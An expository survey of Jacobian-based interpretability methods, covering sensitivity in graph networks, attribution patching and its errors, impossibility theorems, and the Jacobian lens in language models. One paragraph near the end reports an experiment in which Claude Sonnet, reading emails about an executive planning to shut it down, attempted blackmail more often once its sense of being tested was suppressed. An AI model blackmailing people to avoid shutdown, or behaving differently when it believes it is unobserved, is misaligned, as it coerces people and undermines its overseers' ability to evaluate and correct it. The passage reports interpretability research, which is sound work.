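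A high average sensitivity isn't desirable in this task. A network that solves it perfectly outputs the matching neighbour's value and ignores the others. With eight neighbours, its output carries 3 bits about the relevant value and nothing about the other seven. If the output is highly sensitive to those seven, they interfere with the answer, like the extra inputs in the sum above.

Blayney and colleagues therefore divided the average Jacobian norm for the matching neighbour by that for the others. A ratio of 1 means that the output responds equally to relevant and irrelevant values. This ratio tracked failure. In every GCN, it fell quickly to 1 at about the number of neighbours where accuracy began to drop. In gLSTM, it levelled off and began to decline slowly when the number of neighbours reached the memory's dimension. In the version with random vectors, GCN never solved the task at any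 size, and its ratio stayed close to 1 throughout.

This selectivity comes from gLSTM's memory formula. The derivative of the output with respect to $v_n$ is $k_n \cdot q$ times the identity matrix, so it is the identity for the matching neighbour and zero for the others. GCN instead adds the query's message to the neighbours' messages, so only the nonlinear steps that follow can make its response to one neighbour depend on the query.

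The ratio is easier to interpret than the average norm, but it has limits as a diagnostic. Computing it requires knowing which input is relevant, which is often unknown outside synthetic tasks. A low ratio also comes close to restating the failure, because a network can hardly return the right value without responding more to it than to the others. Even when the ratio is well above 1, most of the sensitivity can be to irrelevant inputs. For example, with 16 neighbours and a ratio of 5, the matching neighbour accounts for a quarter of the total sensitivity.

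### Mixed second derivatives

Selective sensitivity means that the response to one input changes with another input, and a mixed second derivative measures exactly that. Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023), in *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, define the maximal mixing of nodes $u$ and $v$ in a network with a single output $y$ as

$$\mathrm{mix}(v,u) = \max_{x}\,\max_{\alpha,\beta}\left|\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_v^{\alpha}\,\partial x_u^{\beta}}\right|,$$

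where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ run over the components of the two input vectors, and $x$ over all inputs. They propose its reciprocal as a measure of over-squashing. For $\tanh(x_u + x_v)$ with inputs between 0 and 1, the mixing is 0.77, and for $\exp(x_u + x_v)$ it is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Mixing measures interaction between inputs, not information. If $x_u$ and $x_v$ are each 0 or 1, the output $x_u + 2x_v$ determines both inputs, but its mixing is zero. Mixing also requires a function with second derivatives. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u + x_v - 1)$, the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, even though the effect of $x_u$ depends on $x_v$.

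Di Giovanni and colleagues bound the mixing a message-passing network can produce between nodes $u$ and $v$ by summing over pairs of paths, one from each node, that meet at some node. Two nodes $r$ steps apart can't mix in fewer than $r/2$ layers, because no node has yet received information from both. With at least $r/2$ layers, the bound depends on $w$, the largest spectral norm of the weight matrices. After one layer, the mixing between two leaves of a star with $N$ leaves is at most $w^2/N$ if messages are linear and the activation's slope and curvature don't exceed 1. With 100 leaves, a mixing of 1 therefore requires $w$ to be at least 10, even though the leaves are only two steps apart.

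The number of components in the hidden vectors doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound allows a wider network more mixing only if its weight matrices also have larger spectral norms. Di Giovanni and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the network's depth and weight norm together, not how much a vector can store.

One theorem shows that if the weights are bounded and the task needs enough mixing between two nodes, the required depth grows with the commute time between them. But in many ordinary cases the theorem gives no useful lower bound on depth, because it subtracts a term that is large in poorly connected graphs. For opposite nodes on a ring of 101 nodes, in a plain GCN, the bound is positive only if the mixing is above about 1,000.

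The experiments support the general trend better than that example suggests. Di Giovanni and colleagues took 12,000 molecular graphs, gave two nodes in each a random number between 0 and 1, and set all other features to zero. They then trained four kinds of graph network to output $\tanh(x_u + x_v)$. With 11 layers, errors grew as the commute time between the two nodes increased. At a high commute time, seven layers were enough for the two numbers to meet, but one architecture did best with 16 layers and the other three with 32. Replacing the target with $\exp(x_u + x_v)$ raised the relative error of all four, including from 2.4% to 4.3% for GCN and from 0.6% to 3.3% for GraphSAGE. A small ordinary network that received both numbers directly learned the two functions equally well, so the larger errors can't be explained just by the exponential being harder to fit.

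Blayney and colleagues applied the mixing measure to Neighbor Associative Recall, using the mixed derivative of the central node's output with respect to the query's key and a neighbour's value. Mixing was consistently higher in gLSTM than in GCN. In GCN, it collapsed above eight neighbours, where accuracy also dropped, while the average Jacobian norm later rose again. In gLSTM, it levelled off and slowly declined once the neighbours outnumbered the memory's dimensions, but this pattern was less clear than it was in the ratio.

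One would expect this from gLSTM's formula, because the response to $v_n$ is $k_n \cdot q$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $k_n$, which isn't zero. Unlike the ratio, the mixing measure doesn't require knowing which neighbour is relevant, only that the query should affect how the network treats the neighbours. It takes much more computation, and Blayney and colleagues had to restrict it to some of the input components. The definition also takes the maximum over all possible inputs, but they averaged the largest values they found over test examples, so a low measured value doesn't prove that a network can't mix two nodes.

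## How well does the Jacobian predict the effect of real changes?

The Jacobian predicts the effect of small enough changes well, but its predictions for large ones can be badly wrong. Replacing a word or deleting a node's features is usually a large change. Researchers have compared gradient predictions with measured effects in language models, and found close agreement in some cases and none in others.

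### The first-order prediction and its error

Let $f$ be one number in the output, and let $\delta$ be a change to the input. If $f$ is smooth,

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J(x)\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta + r(\delta),$$

where $J(x)$ is the row of first derivatives and $H(x)$ the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order prediction keeps only the first two terms. If the second derivatives change by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the way, the remainder $r(\delta)$ is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$ in size. For short steps the quadratic term usually dominates the error, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

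The prediction is good when the slope barely changes between $x$ and $x+\delta$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates saturation with an output that amounts to $1 - e^{-5x}$, which has a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Lowering $x$ from 1 by different amounts gives:

| Step | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.00034 | −0.00035 | 1.03 |
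| 0.1 | −0.0034 | −0.0044 | 1.30 |
| 1 | −0.034 | −0.993 | 29.5 |

The prediction is no better when starting from the other end, at $x = 0$. The slope there is 5, so the predicted change from raising $x$ to 1 is 5, about five times the actual change of 0.993. Splitting the change into ten steps and using the slope in the middle of each gives 0.983, which is close to the actual change. Integrated gradients uses the same idea.

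In a ReLU network, the Jacobian exactly predicts the effect of a change until the change is large enough to switch some ReLU on or off. Second derivatives can't be used to predict when this will happen.

### Exact reconstruction at one input

Networks made of ReLUs and linear layers without biases satisfy $f(x) = J(x)\,x$ exactly. At a given input, each ReLU layer multiplies its vector by a diagonal matrix $D_i$ of ones and zeros, so

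$$f(x) = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\, x.$$

Unless some ReLU receives exactly zero, a small enough change in $x$ leaves every $D_i$ unchanged, so the product multiplying $x$ is the Jacobian. With biases, the Jacobian times the input generally no longer equals the output. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 1)$ has slope 1 at $x_u = 5$, so the slope times the input is 5, but the output is 4.

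The identity splits the output into one contribution $J_{vu}x_u$ per input, but a contribution doesn't always predict the effect of removing that input. For example, when $x_u = 3$ and $x_w = 1$, the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - x_w)$ is 2, with contributions of 3 and −1. The contribution of 3 predicts that setting $x_u$ to zero will lower the output to −1, but the output falls only to 0 because a ReLU returns 0 for negative inputs.

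Language models don't satisfy the identity, because they contain attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, restores it by treating parts of the computation as constants during differentiation. Each operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ depends on the input. Golden freezes $A(x)$ at its current value and differentiates only the other factor:

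- In the Swish activation, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, the frozen part is the sigmoid.
- In normalisation, it is the number that divides the vector.
- In attention, it is the attention weights.

The result is one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the products reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian didn't come close to reproducing the output.

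The exact match holds only at the input where Golden froze the terms, so a user must compute new matrices for every text. For example, normalising a vector whose single component is 3 divides it by 3 and returns 1. Freezing the divisor at 3 gives a slope of 1/3, and $\tfrac13 \times 3$ reproduces the output exactly. But the output is 1 for every positive input, so the true derivative is zero.

For Swish at $x = 2$, the ordinary slope is 1.091 and the frozen slope is 0.881. Which one predicts better depends on the change:

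| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Ordinary slope | Frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.096 | 1.091 | 0.881 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |

The frozen slope $A$ exactly predicts the effect of removing the whole input, because $A \cdot 0 = 0$ whatever $A$ is. It isn't exact for removing one token from a text, because the other tokens' attention weights and normalisation would also change.

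### Redundant inputs

Some errors come from combinations of inputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the output is

$$f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b).$$

At $a = b = 1$ the output is 1, and the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$, $1-b$ and $1-a$, are both zero. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The derivatives correctly predict each single removal, but adding those predictions misses the entire effect of removing both.

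The mixed second derivative is −1, and including it exactly predicts the effect of removing both inputs: $1 + (-1)(-1)(-1) = 0$. But with three redundant inputs and the output $1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$, all first and second derivatives are zero at $a = b = c = 1$, and removing any two inputs has no effect. Integrated gradients avoids this problem here by starting from a baseline where all inputs are absent. With two inputs, it gives each a score of ½.

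Edin, Christensen and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in the attention of language models (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). Suppose a head gives weights of ½, ½ and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If only the first score is suppressed, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. If the first two scores are suppressed together, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

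The derivative misses this too. Let $\alpha_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ the derivative of the model's output $y$ with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \ne j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference between them is zero and the derivative is close to zero. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights and found them in every input they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one separately.

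### Patching in language models

Activation patching measures what an internal component contributes. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as one that names Barcelona and asks for the country, and another that names Beijing. The researcher then repeats the first run with one component's vector replaced by its value from the second, and records how much the answer changes. If the vector is $a$ in the first run and $a + \delta$ in the second, and $M$ is a score such as the log-probability of "Spain", the measured effect is

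$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

This takes a separate run for every component. In *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the measurement with the first-order prediction

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta,$$

which needs only two forward runs and one backward pass for all components together.

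Kramár and colleagues used the Jacobian to rank model components by their estimated effect, then measured the effects of the top-ranked ones directly. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this approach found the largest effects with less computation than the other fast methods they tried. The important components it missed fell into two groups.

The first group involved saturated attention. By the formula above, an attention weight of 0.0001 barely responds to small changes in its score. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 9.2 here. If only one other position competes for attention, a rise of that size increases the weight to 0.5, while the first-order prediction is an increase of 0.0009.

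In the second group, a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose its direct effect on the output is 10 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.99, that estimate is only 11% off, but the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 1.

Kramár and colleagues corrected for saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. To correct for cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For attention components in one test, most of the improvement came from the saturation correction.

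A method that finds good candidates can still measure their effects poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, which scatter alone explains. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a regression slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two variables' spreads, so the estimated and measured effects had nearly the same spread. The slope therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are.

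Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues found an even weaker relationship in *RelP* (2025). They gave models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the models had to name the recipient. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, compared with 0.956 for their own method.

### Corrected estimates

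*RelP* replaces the gradient with coefficients that treat attention weights, normalisation and the gate in each activation function as constants. These are essentially the terms that Golden freezes. Ignoring how these terms change can improve a prediction because, as the Swish example shows, a frozen slope can be better for a large change even though it is worse for a small one. *Whose Effect Is It?* provides another reason, which is that patching a model's whole state at one place kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. *RelP* improved predictions less for the outputs of attention layers.

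Another approach is to add the quadratic term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ with one extra backward pass, without building the matrix $H$. They also tried dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one. Their error measure takes the five components with the largest measured effects, averages the absolute errors, and divides by the range of measured effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had errors between 7% and 69%. Some examples:

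| Model and task | Attribution patching | Quadratic correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the third row, the change was too large for a single quadratic correction, which overshot and doubled the error. Most of the curvature came from later layers. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%.

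Curvature doesn't easily explain the errors that remain on the factual tasks. For any smooth network, integrating the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$ gives the whole measured effect. On facts in Gemma 2 2B, the error was 40.7% for the five-step correction and 40.6% for integrated gradients with ten steps. If both methods had converged, they should have matched the measurement. Either the gradient changes sharply at points on the path that both methods missed, or the estimates and measurements differ in some other way.

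Dividing the size of the quadratic term by that of the first-order estimate gives a warning score. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is more useful for choosing which components to measure than which to discard.

Measuring some components directly can also correct the estimates for others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a representative sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the components with the largest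 estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

On factual tasks, carrying corrections over from earlier prompts to later ones cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%, but on one task in Qwen 2.5 it raised the error by 52%.

Edin and colleagues try to estimate the joint effect of several changes. Their method flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that positions with similar values no longer hide each other's influence. It also freezes normalisation and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. For example, changing $x$ from 3 to zero reduces $(4x)(5x)$ by 180, but the slope at $x = 3$ predicts a reduction of 360, which halving corrects.

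One benchmark scores how much of a model's performance a selected set of connections preserves. The method averaged 2.13 on it, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients. But Zhang and Wang found the method significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with the effects of patching one component at a time. An estimate of joint effects should differ from those effects wherever components are redundant.

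*Failure by Interference* (2025) reports using activation patching, which measures effects directly, because fast approximations didn't find sufficiently faithful sets of components in preliminary tests.

### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simpler test. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a network's prediction. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the maps change. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers' weights were randomised.

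Later work questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the outcome depends partly on the images and the task, because a map can look similar before and after randomisation if the object stands out. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' activity unchanged, so a faithful map may rightly stay similar. They also found that common similarity measures favour noisy maps.

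The ordinary Jacobian depends on the weights by definition, so the fact that it changes when they are randomised is little evidence that it predicts the effects of large changes well. Randomised weights are more useful as a control. For example, sensitivity in the Mamba models decayed with distance even before training.

### What impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular scores can be no better than guessing at how a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

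- They are complete: the scores of all features add up to the output minus its average over a baseline.
- They are linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different subsets of the other features. Plain gradients don't have both, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

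Now fix an input and a feature, and choose two descriptions of how the output varies as that feature moves by up to $\delta$, such as "rises" and "falls" at given rates. The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to take values beyond this range, and the baseline must give some probability to values outside it, whether near or far. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that follow either description within the range and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Then any rule that chooses between the descriptions from the scores alone satisfies

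$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models that follow the first description. Sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is its lowest probability of being right over all models that follow the second. A coin toss achieves equality.

Let $f_1(x) = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ and $f_2 = -f_1$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions are zero at both points, so any complete method must give the feature $x$ a score of zero. But the derivatives at $x = 1$ distinguish the functions, because $f_1$ has slope 1 there and $f_2$ has slope −1.

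The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't imply that these scores fail on a particular trained network. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the scores could predict if the output would rise and if it was unusually responsive. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

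They also prove that gradients can perfectly separate responsive from unresponsive models if the size of the change, $\delta$, is small enough. As stated, one value of $\delta$ has to work for every model in the class, which requires a shared limit on curvature. Without one, the class could contain the constant 0 and $Cz^2$ for every $C$, where $z$ is the change in the feature. All these functions have slope zero at $z = 0$, but for any fixed $\delta$, a large enough $C$ makes the output change a lot. If no second derivative exceeds $B$ in size, gradients can separate models whose output changes by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ from those whose output changes by at most $\varepsilon\delta/2$, provided $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/(2B)$.

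*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and equally good models disagree about them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scores for groups can succeed. In the redundancy example above, a single score of 1 for $a$ and $b$ together would correctly describe the effect of removing both.

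### Checks on a Jacobian reading

These results support five checks before anyone treats a sensitivity as the effect of a real change:

1. Try several step sizes. Move the input 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the way to its replacement, and compare the prediction with the measured change each time. If the relative error grows in proportion to the step, a quadratic correction will probably help. A sudden jump suggests a kink or saturation.
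2. Use realistic replacements. In the factual tasks above, Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random token, which can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Swapping one name for another keeps the rest of the sentence meaningful. The result still depends on the replacement, so it helps to try more than one.
3. Remove inputs jointly. Testing every pair among 1,000 components takes 499,500 runs, but random subsets are cheaper. Kramár and colleagues include each component in a subset with probability $p$, then compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. For the two redundant inputs above, this gives each an effect of size $p$, so a very small $p$ would still miss them.
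4. Repeat the measurement with random weights, using several random seeds. Any pattern that also appears in untrained networks may come from the architecture.
5. Repeat it at higher numerical precision. When Bilodeau and colleagues made their changes very small, rounding kept some outputs completely constant. Measured effects need this check too, since each is a small difference between two large numbers. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final scores in 64-bit arithmetic, their improvement of 17% to 26% became 10% to 23%.

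## What does an averaged Jacobian reveal about a language model's internal state?

Averaging a language model's Jacobian over many texts gives a fixed matrix that translates the model's internal vectors into words. These words often name concepts that the model is using but hasn't written, and changing the corresponding directions often changes its answer. But averaging can hide directions that have a strong effect in every text, so a concept's absence from these words is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

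Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method as the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### From a Jacobian to a list of words

The lens for layer $\ell$ takes four steps:

1. **Differentiate.** Run the model on a text and take the Jacobian block from the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ to the final-layer vector at position $t'$, for the same position and every later one.
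2. **Average.** Average these blocks over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

3. **Apply.** In a new text, multiply a layer-$\ell$ vector $h$ by $J_\ell$. This one matrix stands in for all the layers above $\ell$.
4. **Translate.** Normalise the result and multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses to turn final vectors into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

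An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies $W_U$ to $h$ directly. This assumes that every layer stores a concept in the same direction. Suppose the middle layers store "spider" in the first of two components, but $W_U$ maps the first component to "the" and the second to "spider". The logit lens decodes (1, 0) as "the". If the later layers move the first component into the second, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and returns "spider".

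The tuned lens also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer rather than the steps that lead there.

The lens applies a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, to the whole vector $h$. The definition doesn't guarantee that the result describes what the model is computing, so evidence for the lens has to come from experiments.

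### What the readouts contain

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 is given the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 ranks first in the readouts, then 42 some layers later, and finally the answer, 49.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The Jacobian lens did better at finding intermediate concepts even when the Jacobian was averaged over only ten texts, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

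Much of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in a commentary that Anthropic invited, part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball before the text shows whether that fact will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Versions of the lens that consider a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests.

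### Changing and removing directions

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a lens vector, the direction in layer $\ell$ that on average most raises the score of one token. To test whether a model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues wrote part of the activation as a combination of two lens vectors, say 3 times "spider" plus 0 times "ant", and swapped the two coefficients. They left the part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. After the swap, Sonnet answered 6, the number of legs on an ant, instead of 8, the number on a spider.

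On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate for a random alternative from the same category made the answer matching that alternative the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate, rather than that the vector for an intermediate such as "spider" already contains some of the direction for its answer, "8".

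The model can also use the same direction in several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap.

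Removing directions had similar effects. The experimenters removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to output. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

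Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying this content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of middle-layer heads whose weights copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, then switched them off. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 readout tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. They also added a concept's lens vector to the vectors of a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with all heads on and 9% with the selected heads off. This second test is direct evidence about information flow, because the concept was added at one set of positions and the model reported it at another.

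### A small share of the variance

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than components in its vectors, so a combination of enough lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, can form with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

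To see what the rest does, they built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts about each concept. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part held 6% to 7% of the variance in a test where the model thought of an item and named it, and 10% to 15% in a test with two-step questions. They swapped one part at a time:

| What the swap changed | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
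|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

A component of an activation can account for little of the variance and still have a large effect on the output. Suppose an activation is $(10x, z)$, where $x$ and $z$ are independent with variance 1. If the output depends only on $z$, then the component that determines it has only about 1% of the variance. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

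### Replication and commentaries

Nanda and two collaborators built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 texts. The results were mixed:

- Swaps in the naming experiment had a weak but positive effect.
- The tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked.
- On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
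- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

The third result leaves open the explanation that Anthropic's timing test was meant to exclude. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be related, in which case changing one partly changes the other, and the model need not compute the capital from the country. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that experimental error or a weaker model might explain the failures. He still finds it convincing that models store intermediate results in directions the lens can find, which is the main claim.

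Nanda is more sceptical of interventions where the model then writes a long text. In one of these, Sonnet read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Removing the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" cut the rate at which it called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The removal may have changed what the model believed, or it may only have made the model less likely to write those words, and what a model writes affects what it does next.

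Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the global workspace proposed by a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. In a commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some internal representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so their wide effects are unsurprising and could come from unrelated mechanisms.

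The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache question the estimate that around 25 lens vectors are active at once, because several tokens can describe one idea. Later experiments support them. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 tokens at any given point, even counting every middle layer. When the words shared a category, the readout filled with words from that category, including many that Sonnet hadn't yet read.

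### What averaging hides

An average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that go into it. Take two contexts with the Jacobians

$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(K_1 + K_2) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first Jacobian leaves the two components unchanged and the second swaps them, so neither loses any information. But their average maps (1, −1) to zero. A change in this direction passes through at full strength in both contexts, with opposite signs, so the lens doesn't detect it. The two effects cancel because the average keeps their signs, as with the mean derivative of $x^2$.

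Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of average and individual Jacobians in four open-weight models, and their plots show the average standing apart from the individual ones. They also work out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the length of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response at later positions. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of $a$ that remains after averaging over later positions within a text, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that remainder left after averaging over texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, with only one later position, (1, −1) has $a = 1$, $\rho_\tau = 1$ and $\rho_c = 0$. A direction whose effect alternates between 1 and −1 from one position to the next has a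 lag coherence near zero. The lens therefore picks up content that stays relevant for a while and means the same thing across texts, such as a topic, more strongly than content that changes from word to word, such as grammar.

Ostrow and colleagues tested this on small two-layer transformers that predicted tokens from three hidden variables. Each variable moved around a ring of states, and the tokens revealed its state only some of the time. Since the experimenters controlled the variables, they could change one factor at a time:

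- **Size.** The variables kept to their course with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 per step and otherwise jumped at random. The lens ranked the most persistent one highest in every training run.
- **Lag coherence.** On a ring of eight states, the variables moved 0, 2 or 4 places per step. At 4 places, the effect of an observation reverses at every step. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run at one layer and in all but one at the other.
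- **Context coherence.** A separate signal sometimes inverted what a token revealed. The order again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier. The variable with a predicted coherence of zero had a much higher one in the transformers.

Lenses that give successive positions rotating weights instead of equal ones picked out the moving variables that the ordinary lens suppressed, so the information was already in the model. The theory predicts the ranking well in these toy models, but nobody has tested it in the same controlled way on a large language model.

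### The lens as a regression

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a more favourable interpretation of the average. If $h$ is a single Gaussian number and $f$ is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

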